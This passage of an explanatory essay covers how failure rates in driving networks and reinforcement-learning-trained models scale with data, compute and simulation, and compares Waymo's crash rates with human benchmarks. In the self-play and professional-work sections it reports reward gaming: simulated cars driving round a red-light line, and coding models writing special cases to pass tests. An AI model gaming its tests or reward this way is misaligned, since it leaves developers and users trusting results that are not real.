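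*Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives this exponent and checks it by experiment. For an *α* of 1.3, the predicted exponent was 0.231 and the measured one was 0.240. For an *α* of 2.1, the prediction was 0.524 and the measurement was 0.550. At the predicted exponents, cutting failures tenfold would take about 20,000 times as much data in the first case and about 80 times as much in the second. So a small exponent may come mostly from how rarely the important examples turn up, which a developer can change.

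Suppose a situation arises once in a million miles and a network needs a thousand examples to learn it. If the developer collects data at random, they have to train the network on a billion miles of driving. If the cars can recognise the situation and save it, they still have to drive the billion miles, but the developer only has to label and train on a thousand clips. A simulator that can generate convincing examples removes the need for most of the driving too. However, someone has to know the situation exists before they can search for it or simulate it.

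Baniodeh and colleagues report that Zheng's team, using four million demonstrations of 23 kinds of scenario, achieved significant gains by raising the share of rare scenarios. According to Jeon and colleagues, the same work found that adding rare scenarios was more effective than sampling at random.

*CriticalScenes* (2026) generates photorealistic dangerous scenes and uses them for training. In 2,000 simulated runs through situations that threatened a collision, the driving network SparseDrive crashed 52.7% of the time before this training and 28.2% afterwards. The retrained network also had more paths to choose from, but that change alone raised the collision rate to 57.0%, so the improvement came from the new training data. It crashed less even though its plans were further from the recorded human paths, which is another reason to distrust open-loop scores.

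The same data did little for a different network, UniAD, which went from 66.7% to 65.2% and got slightly worse in frontal and side collisions. SparseDrive improved by only about a quarter of a nine and still crashed in more than a quarter of the runs. These runs are far more dangerous than normal driving, so the rates can't be compared with those of human drivers. But SparseDrive's result shows that well-chosen data can nearly halve failures in the situations it targets. Getting the same reduction by increasing compute would take about 500 times as much, at an exponent of 0.1.

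Targeted training can also make a car brake when there is no danger. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes training driving networks further on the cases they got wrong. After this training, a network called AutoVLA avoided a collision in 74% of cases, up from 56%, and slowed down in anticipation of danger in 58%, up from 22%. But in matching scenes without danger, needless braking rose to 13% and the car made less progress. Another network in the paper had a perfect collision score before the extra training because it hardly moved. A collision rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports how much driving the car did.

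Data selection also has theoretical limits. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) works out when training on a selected subset beats training on everything, and finds that the best selection rule depends on the circumstances. *Data Curation Through the Lens of Spectral Dynamics* (2025) argues that any fixed rule for keeping or discarding examples brings only a limited gain and can't improve the exponent in the long run. Roughly, if a rule makes every rare situation a hundred times more common in the training set, the developer gets a one-time gain equivalent to having a hundred times more data on those situations, and then failures fall with additional data at the same rate as before.

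This favours choosing data repeatedly over filtering it once. When a developer repeatedly finds a system's current failures and retrains on them, as Waymo does with its data flywheel, the selection of data changes as the system improves. The published evidence doesn't show how long this process keeps reducing failures. The experiments above cover a round or two of training, and each new round has to find rarer failures than the last.

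### The march of nines

Karpathy's "march of nines" seems to contradict the table above. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy says "every single nine is the same amount of work". He remembers having a perfect drive around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014 and thinking the product was very close.

If each nine needs at least a hundred times the compute of the one before, each can take the same amount of work only if the compute available per year of work grows exponentially. Suppose a developer's compute grows tenfold every two years. A nine then takes four years at an exponent of 0.5 and 20 years at an exponent of 0.1. Karpathy's rule is therefore consistent with a power law, but only while this growth continues and the constant is negligible.

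Karpathy estimates that Tesla went through two or three nines in his five years there. At an exponent of 0.5, that would have taken between 10,000 and a million times the compute. Patel suggests in the interview that the world's supply of AI compute might grow more than a hundredfold by the end of the decade. A developer whose training compute grew a hundredfold would cut failures by 90%, or one nine, at an exponent of 0.5, but by only 37% at 0.1. So if Karpathy's estimate is anywhere near right, much of Tesla's progress probably came from better data, better methods and engineers fixing particular faults. But Karpathy was speaking from memory, wasn't sure of the number and didn't say what counted as a failure.

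These other improvements change different parts of the formula. A better training method may lower *a*, so that the same compute leaves fewer failures, or raise *b*, so that each further tenfold cut in failures takes less compute. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), for example, reports that driving networks gain more from additional data when they also learn to predict how the scene will develop, because a recording of the driver's actions alone gives them little to learn from. Better sensors can lower *k*, which eventually becomes necessary because the failure rate can't fall below it. If *k* is 0.05%, more compute alone can bring a system to 99.9% success, but reaching 99.99% requires removing most of *k*.

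Changing the training method can also reduce failures when adding data doesn't. Jeon and colleagues trained networks by reinforcement learning on at most 10,000 scenes, and by imitation on up to about 80,000. The reinforcement-learning networks still had much lower collision rates and covered 99% of the distance to their goals.

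## What does reinforcement learning in simulated environments add?

Jeon and colleagues' reinforcement-learning networks probably learned more from fewer scenes because imitation only covers situations that competent drivers get into. A small steering error can take an imitating car outside those situations, as in Naumann and colleagues' highway tests. Its next error will probably be larger and take it further outside them.

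Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how quickly such errors can accumulate. Let *H* be the number of decisions in a trip, and let *ε* be the chance that the network departs from the expert's choice at any one decision, in situations the expert would have reached. The chance of at least one mistake by decision *t* is at most *tε*. In the worst case the car never recovers from its first mistake, so adding these chances over the trip gives the average number of decisions affected, which is at most about *εH*²/2. Ignoring constant factors, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of *H* and *εH*².

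Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second for a minute and goes wrong once in 10,000 decisions. If it recovered from each mistake at once, an average of 0.06 of its 600 decisions would be affected by a mistake. In the worst case the average would be 18, and on a two-minute trip it would be 72. More recordings can make the error rate *ε* smaller, but the worst case still grows with the square of the trip's length. For this reason, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* that more data alone will not solve this problem with imitation.

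One remedy is to let the network drive during training and ask an expert what it should have done in the situations it reached. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced this method, called DAgger. Mistakes can then grow roughly in proportion to the length of the trip. According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), the *H*² in the bound becomes *μH*, where *μ* reflects how much harm one wrong action does if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For drifting within a lane, *μ* is small. DAgger's guarantee is weakest for the most dangerous errors, such as pulling out in front of a lorry, where *μ* is very large because nobody can undo the mistake.

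Recordings of good driving also contain very few crashes. A network that copies them gets no direct information that hitting a cyclist is worse than braking a little late, because both are departures from what the driver did. Reinforcement learning provides that information through the reward and lets the network practise recovering from its own mistakes.

### A training loop, step by step

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, used about the simplest version of the loop that works:

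1. The simulator sets up a scene from a nine-second traffic recording published by Waymo. It keeps the road, the cars' starting positions and the places where they ended up. One network then drives up to 64 cars at once. This is self-play, because every car shares the road with copies of itself.
2. Ten times a second, the network chooses an action for each car from 91 combinations of acceleration and steering. It bases the choice on the road and vehicles within 50 metres. The simulator moves the cars accordingly.
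3. A car earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.
4. Part of the network predicts how many points each car can expect from its current position. If an action turns out better than predicted, the training algorithm makes it more likely in similar positions, and if it turns out worse, less likely. The algorithm limits the size of each change, and then the loop starts again.

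The simulated cars crashed constantly at first. After a day of training on a single graphics processor, they reached their destinations in 99.8% of 10,000 new scenes, while 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Each scene lasts nine seconds, so the cars collided about once per half-hour of driving. A human driver averaging 30 miles an hour drives about 10,000 hours between police-recorded crashes. The simulator counts every slight contact, which makes the simulated cars look worse, but the difference in counting can't explain a gap that large.

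### From Waymo's 2022 study to Gigaflow

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Waymo researchers Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) combined imitation with reinforcement learning. They trained a network on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, and rewarded it for keeping its distance from other vehicles and the road edge and for matching the human driver. Imitation guided the network in familiar situations, and the reward mattered most where there was little human driving to copy.

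The study tested a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning in simulation, using the 1% of scenes that a classifier rated most likely to involve a collision or near miss. The combination had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone, a useful gain but only about a fifth of a nine. Reinforcement learning alone did no better than imitation and drove less naturally, with more swerving and abrupt acceleration. The other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, so the study could not show how real drivers would have reacted.

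In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving network without human data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds at once with up to 150 vehicles in each, and the one network drove them all. Each vehicle had its own randomly chosen reward weights, so some were cautious and others were likely to run red lights. The network drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days. At the reported price of less than $5 per million km, the run cost under $8,000.

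Most of that driving was uneventful, so the researchers discarded up to 80% of it and trained on the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected. Companies are also adopting self-play. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using it to prepare driverless trucks for rare combinations of events.

The trained Gigaflow network averaged over 3 million km between incidents, about six times as far as a human driver goes between police-recorded crashes. But Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured this in their own simulator, with less random noise than in training and with every road user set to put safety first. They also tested the network in Waymax, a simulator built on real traffic scenes, where it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. They judged that the network could have avoided only five of these. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved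 into the network's car or the scene began with two road users overlapping.

Even if that judgement is right, five avoidable collisions in roughly 100 hours of driving amount to about one every 20 hours, compared with one incident every 17.5 years in Gigaflow. The Waymax scenes include many merges and difficult turns, which explains some of the difference. The rest suggests that the 3 million km figure depends heavily on which other drivers are on the road. The researchers point out that all their work took place in simulation and largely left out perception, which is recognising what the sensors show.

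### More maps and half an hour of human driving

Gigaflow's network trained on variants of only eight synthetic maps. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested how much map variety matters by training networks on between 10 and 50,000 maps. Each map was a short stretch of road from Waymo's recordings, with starting positions and destinations but no human driving. Every network practised by self-play for the equivalent of about 63 years.

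The researchers then chose the 200 test scenes in which the car's route crossed the most other routes, and filled them with other cars that followed simple rules. A collision counted as the car's fault if the car drove into something in front of it.

| Training maps | At-fault collisions | All collisions | At-fault collisions with 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 46.6% | 33.1% |
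| 100 | 28.9% | 34.6% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | 10.1% | 4.4% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 9.0% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% | 7.6% | 2.8% |

In training without human data, the at-fault collision rate fell as a power of the number of maps, with an exponent of about 0.43 between 10 and 1,000 maps and about 0.26 between 1,000 and 10,000. Beyond 10,000 maps, the rate stopped improving, and its rise from 3.2% to 3.8% could easily be chance. Total collisions were still falling, so the extra maps may have helped a little. Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the remaining failures occur because cars in nine-second scenes rarely have to negotiate with each other. If so, a developer would gain more from scenes with difficult merges than from another 50,000 maps of the same kind.

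Self-play also allows cars to settle on habits that no human driver would expect. To prevent this, the researchers trained a separate network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving and penalised the self-play network for departing from the imitating network's choices. In 10,000 ordinary scenes with replayed human traffic, the at-fault collision rate fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. A network trained mainly by imitation on 52 days of human driving had a rate of 1.6%. Using 30 hours of human data instead of 30 minutes did not clearly improve the result further.

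The collisions also became milder. Without human data, about 50 of the 213 at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles an hour, a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely. With human data, about one in 62 did. However, the cars trained with 30 minutes of human data left the road in 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%, and the share of scenes completed without any failure hardly changed. The human data mostly replaced dangerous failures with different ones, which may still be an improvement if the car is leaving an empty road at low speed.

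### What the reward leaves out

These cars earned 1 point for arriving and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. As is usual in reinforcement learning, later points counted for less, here 1% less for every tenth of a second. The average run took 3.8 seconds without human data and 6.4 seconds with it. The discount makes an arrival after 3.8 seconds worth 0.68 points and one after 6.4 seconds worth 0.53. If a crash at 3.8 seconds ended the run, the faster drive could have a crash risk of up to 11% and still have a higher expected score than a slower drive that always arrived. The cars crashed much less often than that, but nobody choosing those numbers would have meant to make the penalty for a crash so small.

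Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) warn in *SPACeR* of the same unnatural acceleration and of overly sharp swerves. They add a reward for each action based on the probability a model of human drivers assigns to it.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports more obvious gaps, which appeared when the researchers tried to build on Gigaflow's approach for a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained on a map of the city with 436 km of lanes. Their simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised any car that crossed it. In 16% of the red-light violations they inspected, the car had moved into the oncoming lane, driven round the end of the line and entered the junction without a penalty. This is reward gaming, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Most of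 the other violations arose because the test simulator defined running a red light differently from the training simulator.

The cars also ignored stop signs unless another vehicle was coming. The researchers had deliberately set no penalty for this, because their map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu. In most of the 117 violations they watched, the car had nobody to give way to, but in 14% it created a dangerous situation.

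The team then staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. When the researchers hid the side road's yield line, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The copies had learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority. A human on the main road would expect the other car to wait, so the same habit could cause a crash in real traffic.

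A programmer could close the traffic-light loophole by also penalising cars for driving through a junction on red. Yielding is harder to reward, because Sisask and colleagues have not found a general rule for deciding whether a car has yielded, and programmers can't write a reward for something they can't define. They suggest using human driving data for such cases. Networks don't always exploit this kind of loophole. Gigaflow's ran very few red lights with what seems to have been a similar reward, though it was about ten times as large. The Tartu team found the loophole only by watching recordings of violations in another simulator, which is a reason to test a network outside the simulator it trained in.

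### Simulated people and simulated roads

A self-play network may also drive well only among similar networks. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested this on 1,000 busy scenes. A run scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or failed to arrive. A self-play network scored 59 out of 100 among similar networks, 45 among rule-following cars and 37 among cars replaying recorded human driving. The researchers conclude that such networks overfit to the drivers they trained with.

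Some of the drop probably occurred because replayed humans don't brake for other cars, which makes them harder for any planner to drive among. A planner with hand-written rules, which had no training partners to overfit to, also fell from 29 to 21 when replayed humans replaced self-play cars. The self-play network lost 38% of its score and the hand-written planner lost 29%, so overfitting may account for the smaller part of the network's loss. The best score with replayed humans, 52, came from a combination that followed the written rules and handed control to the network only when every rule-based option failed.

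Developers can make the simulated world more varied. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) fills real road maps with construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers, and penalises traffic violations directly. Its network used no human demonstrations and came top in two driving benchmarks. Distelzweig and colleagues show that simple lane-following with collision checks does very well on one of them, so the result on the other, which tests unusual situations, is more informative. *SHRED* (2026) gives pedestrians and cyclists their own ways of moving and their own rewards, whereas Gigaflow moved them like vehicles. These additions should help, but developers still have to decide how simulated pedestrians behave.

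Errors in the physics matter because networks learn to exploit any that make a risky manoeuvre look safe. In early experiments, the Tartu team's cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds until the team limited the tyres' grip. The networks also made no meaningful progress in another simulator, CARLA, until the team varied during training how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration, which stopped the networks from relying on one exact set of physics.

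Most of these simulators also give the network the exact positions of nearby objects, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. Rowe and colleagues trained a network on simple rendered images in which road users are boxes, then adapted its perception to real camera images. In a photorealistic simulator it scored an average of 38.5 out of 100, against 35.7 for the same type of network trained on human driving. But on the most extreme scenes, which matter most for safety, it scored only 21.6, against 32.5 for the network trained on human driving.

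### Environments for professional work

Reinforcement learning for language models follows the same loop, in environments like the ones Mechanize builds. An action is some text or a command, and the model is often graded only at the end. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, quotes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, describing this kind of training as a new focus of scaling in 2024.

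The simplest grader is a program that compares a number with the known answer or runs the model's code against a set of tests. For work that no program can check, developers can have experts list what a good answer must contain and use another model to grade answers against the list. This covers far more of what professionals do, but it trains the model to satisfy the grading model, which may accept a wrong answer that is confident and well organised. A coding model can also exploit loopholes in tests by writing special cases for them, much like a car driving round a stop line.

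Some safety-critical tasks suit this kind of training because they have a right answer, such as calculating a drug dose from a patient's weight. A simulator can also score a landing or a reactor shutdown, because engineers understand the physics well enough to compute whether the aircraft or reactor core stayed within its limits. Diagnosis is harder to score. Medical records contain the eventual diagnosis for many patients, but not for those whose disease nobody found, so a model rewarded for matching the records would learn to miss the same cases. Choosing a treatment is harder still, since no record shows what would have happened to the same patient on a different drug. To score a model's decision to stop and ask a human for help, someone has to choose how many unnecessary requests are acceptable for each accident prevented.

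The system also needs failures to learn from during training, and these become scarce as it improves. At its final rate of one incident per 3 million km, Gigaflow's network would have about 500 incidents in another 1.6 billion km, which would cost less than $8,000 to simulate. A language model that fails at a professional task once in a million attempts would need half a billion attempts to fail as often, and each attempt may involve hours of simulated work. A developer can make failures more common by choosing harder cases, as Waymo's researchers did in 2022.

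Much of the published evidence on how scores rise with this training comes from contest mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's results on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Over the training of two successive models, o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%. Failures fell from 74% to 12%, or about 0.8 of a nine. If failures kept falling at this rate as a power law of compute, the exponent would be about 0.2, and the next nine would take 100,000 times the compute.

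That extrapolation is crude because it uses two points from one test. Ord knew of no similar training curves from OpenAI for other benchmarks. These results support Sholto Douglas's claim about expert reliability in mathematics, but they don't show how fast errors would fall in work with slower or vaguer feedback.

### What more reinforcement learning costs

Much of the benefit of this training comes from teaching a language model to write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. A developer can therefore improve the answers with either more training or more inference compute, which is the computing power the model uses each time it runs. Ord compared the two using charts that OpenAI published with o1. Raising inference compute 100-fold increased the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Raising reinforcement-learning compute 100-fold increased it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half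 the gain. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take two 100-fold increases, or about 10,000 times as much training compute.

Later models fit this pattern. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and Ord finds that this improved performance about as much as letting o1 reason for three times as long.

The poor return on reinforcement learning mattered little while it was a tiny part of the total cost. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase takes reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of the cost of the model's initial training on text, which adds only about 9% to the total. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in November 2025 that developers might get one or two more jumps in reasoning ability this way. After that, they would have to rely on longer reasoning, which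 makes every answer cost more.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes the strongest reply. Ord's estimate relies on slopes read from a few data points, and better methods can change the slope. In one study of much smaller training runs, an improved algorithm had more than twice the slope of a common one. Doubling the slope in Ord's comparison would cut the 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold. More varied tasks and environments could also steepen the slope. Epoch AI also estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, so reasoning that is expensive now may become cheaper.

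This is a good reason to treat the 10,000 as a description of OpenAI's early methods rather than a law. The fall in cost is less reassuring for safety-critical work. Some of it comes from training small models to copy large ones, and Epoch AI notes that models that rely heavily on this seem more brittle, which benchmarks may not reveal. Longer reasoning also takes time. A radiologist's software can usually spend several minutes on a scan, but a car has a fraction of a second to decide whether to brake.

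## Do driverless cars crash less than human drivers?

Researchers can compare driving networks in simulation, but they need data from real streets to measure how often driverless cars hurt people. The largest record comes from Waymo's taxis, which had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car by the end of June 2026. For each kind of crash, Waymo compares its taxis' rate with its estimate of the rate for human drivers in the same places.

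| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo (or the human driver's own car) | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

Over the whole distance, these rates mean about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023. Chance has little effect on numbers that large, and a 95% range for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. The serious-injury figure is much less certain because it comes from about three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. Waymo classes a crash as serious only once it has the police report, and it sometimes publishes its data before then. If five more crashes turned out to be serious, the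 reduction would be 86% instead of 95%. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles.

These totals are cumulative, so good early results could hide worse recent ones. But Waymo (2026) had reported 82% fewer injury crashes at 170 million miles. If the reduction over the 100 million miles since then had been only 70%, the overall figure would have dropped to about 78%.

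### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Raw crash counts would make Waymo look much worse than human drivers, because the company has had to report almost any contact. In 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by even one mile an hour. Few drivers would call the police about those. Waymo therefore builds its comparison in five steps:

1. It takes state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use, which excludes freeways.
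2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes.
3. It adjusts the human rate to match the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. But if Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, its benchmark is 4.8.
4. It raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that drivers never reported. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.
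5. It takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It counts an injury to anyone, inside or outside the taxi, regardless of who was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo and crashes in which the Waymo was legally parked, because police records don't count such vehicles either.

The correction for unreported crashes matters less than one might expect. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

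An error in the San Francisco benchmark would change the headline figure considerably, because the area accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts. The benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. In the other four cities combined, Waymo had about 73% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

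Waymo's researchers published this method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles and compared 11 types of crash separately. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle injury crashes also fell significantly.

The latest data show the same pattern. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404. It had seven with pedestrians instead of the predicted 93, and nine with cyclists instead of 65. The smallest improvement was in rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 of these instead of 169, and they made up nearly half of its injury crashes.

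### The insurers' institute checks the result

The main outside check is an IIHS study from July 2026, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which used the reports that Waymo and other companies filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. According to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*, the 1,692 records described 977 separate incidents. The researchers removed incidents on private property, incidents with a person driving and events that weren't really crashes, which left 736.

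The three researchers then read each report and judged whether an ordinary driver would probably have told the police. At least two of them had to agree. They classed 159 of the crashes as definitely or possibly reportable, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no driver.

Waymo's cars had 64 reportable crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles during that time, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same places and years had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Because there were only 64 crashes, the rough 95% range for that reduction is 60% to 76%. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction.

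The 68% is lower than Waymo's 82% because it includes crashes that only damaged property. The two sources almost agree on injury crashes. In an early Waymo study of 7.1 million miles, the cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes, a similar gap. One possible reason is that early braking turns some injury crashes into minor ones.

The agreement on injuries is stronger evidence because the two methods adjust for unreported crashes in opposite ways. Waymo raises the human count, while Teoh and colleagues reduce the Waymo count by leaving out crashes they judged unlikely to be reported to the police, such as those where someone complained of pain but left the scene.

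The comparison may still understate Waymo's advantage, because it includes every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would report but only the human crashes that someone did report. Half of human crashes go unreported. If all of those were serious enough to count, the human crash rate would double and Waymo's would be 84% lower than the human rate. Many were probably too minor to count, so the right correction is smaller.

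The results for individual cities agree less well.

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, to December 2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

The Austin result from IIHS means very little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have had two or three crashes over that distance at the average rate for the four cities, so one crash more or less would have changed the result greatly. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin.

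The difference between the two studies is harder to explain in San Francisco. The correction for unreported injuries isn't the main reason, because Waymo's reduction there would still be about 85% without it. Part of the difference may arise because Waymo adjusted for the areas where it drives, while IIHS used regional mileage. San Franciscans may also report fewer minor crashes than people elsewhere, which would make human drivers look better in the IIHS count. Neither study measures these effects separately, so the evidence that Waymo has an advantage in San Francisco is stronger than the evidence for how large it is.

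### What insurance claims add

Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims. People make these claims against a driver they hold responsible for damage or injury. If another car hits a Waymo waiting at a red light, the crash appears in Waymo's crash count but usually wouldn't lead to a successful claim against Waymo. Claims are therefore a better guide than crash counts to who was responsible.

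The first Swiss Re study, which was peer-reviewed, covered 3.8 million miles and compared Waymo with human drivers in the same zip codes. Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims. A larger study covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Waymo helped conduct the larger study, so it is not fully independent, but it uses insurance claims to measure harm, unlike the crash studies.

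### Could something else explain the gap?

Waymo supplies the driverless mileage in these comparisons, and federal rules don't require it to report mileage. If it overstated the figure, every crash rate would look too low. But for its injury-crash rate to equal the human benchmark, its true mileage would have to be about 48 million miles instead of the reported 271 million. Waymo would find it hard to hide an error that large, because it sells rides and publishes its mileage for each small area of a city.

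*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types. Jang used a language model to sort companies' crash reports into the categories that NHTSA uses for human crashes. The share of crashes that involved a turn across another vehicle's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang counted. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56.

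The mix of crash types can't show that driverless cars crash less overall. But inflated mileage wouldn't change the mix, because it would lower the rate of every type of crash by the same proportion. The mix differs in the direction we would expect from Waymo's rates.

A more serious problem is that the companies also write the crash reports. In 512 crashes, a separate data field listed a police agency, but Jang's model classified 240 of them as not reportable, nearly always because the company's account didn't mention the police. Teoh and colleagues also read these accounts, so they may have missed some reportable crashes. But even if they had missed as many Waymo crashes as they counted, Waymo's rate would still have been 37% below the human rate.

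Waymo's cars may crash less because they are newer than the average car. To test this, Waymo (2024) compared its insurance claims with those for cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which had features such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. These figures imply that the newer cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car, so car age explains only a small part of the gap between Waymo and the average car.

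Waymo may also drive in easier conditions than people do. Snow is unlikely to make much difference, because the human benchmark covers the same cities and none of them gets much. But the records of human mileage are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so a taxi service that does more of its driving then would face harder conditions than the drivers in the benchmark. It would face easier conditions if it paused during storms while people kept driving.

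Quartz (2026) reports a related objection, that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The adjustment for where the taxis drive partly addresses this, because it compares Waymo with people driving in the same parts of the city. But it can't account for which streets the taxis take within an area. A taxi could have few crashes while turning left across traffic because it turns well, or because its route avoids such turns. Passengers are safer either way, but in the second case the crash record is weaker evidence of how well the system drives.

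Professional maintenance is another advantage, since a taxi company can replace worn tyres that a private owner might ignore. Neither Waymo nor IIHS measures this effect. It seems unlikely to explain the 96% fall in injury crashes at intersections, because most of them probably depend more on judging gaps and obeying signals than on the condition of the car. A driverless taxi service would keep this advantage as it grew, but the advantage could disappear if companies sold the same system to private owners.

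Human ride-hailing drivers would be a useful comparison for Waymo's cars, because they do similar work. Waymo says no public source gives these drivers' crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes. But Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was below the benchmark for human ride-hailing drivers. The study covered a much earlier period than Waymo's latest figures, and its main rates don't separate minor crashes from severe ones.

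### Empty cars and sudden stops

Many Waymo crashes happen when the taxi is empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. Jang found that no passenger was present in 52% of driverless crashes. In the 167 crashes used to compare injuries, someone was hurt in 14% of those involving an empty car and 44% of those involving an occupied one. For crashes with human drivers, the figure was 66%. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes hurt someone.

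Empty cars appear to explain much less than 42% of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes per mile. If every taxi had been occupied, and crashes had injured people as often as they did in Jang's occupied cars, Waymo would have had about 56% more injury crashes. Its rate would then have been about 72% below the benchmark, instead of 82%. This estimate is rough because occupied taxis may take different routes and drive at different speeds from empty ones.

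Waymo's best reply is that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by the same 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. An empty taxi can also injure a pedestrian or someone in another vehicle. Driving empty does prevent some injuries, but that benefit would shrink if future cars spent less time empty.

A driverless car might also brake unexpectedly and cause the driver behind to hit it. A count of all crashes, regardless of fault, includes these collisions. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human drivers' cars. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

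Jang found a similar imbalance among the more serious rear-end crashes of all driverless operators. The driverless car struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck it, compared with a human benchmark of equal numbers. Unexpected braking may still cause some crashes, but not enough to make rear-end collisions more common than for human drivers.

If police had missed no human injury crashes, every Waymo had been occupied and every human had driven a newer car, Waymo would still have had about 49% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and about 23% fewer outside San Francisco. The first assumption is too strong, because people leave many injury crashes unreported. The estimate is also approximate, because it combines adjustments from different data sets. Waymo would be no safer than the average driver only if easier conditions, safer routes and better maintenance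 explained all of the remaining difference.

The crash record can't show how much safer Waymo's cars are than a sober, attentive driver, the comparison Waymo used in its simulation of the Chandler crashes. Waymo says it can't calculate a local crash rate for unimpaired drivers because nobody has reliable figures for how many miles they drive.

### Harms that the crash rate leaves out

If a Waymo stops suddenly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the comparison leaves out that crash unless something touches the Waymo. The same rule applies to human drivers in police records, but the comparison would still favour Waymo if its cars caused more of these crashes than people do. Driverless car companies have to report some of these crashes, but there is no equivalent count for human drivers.

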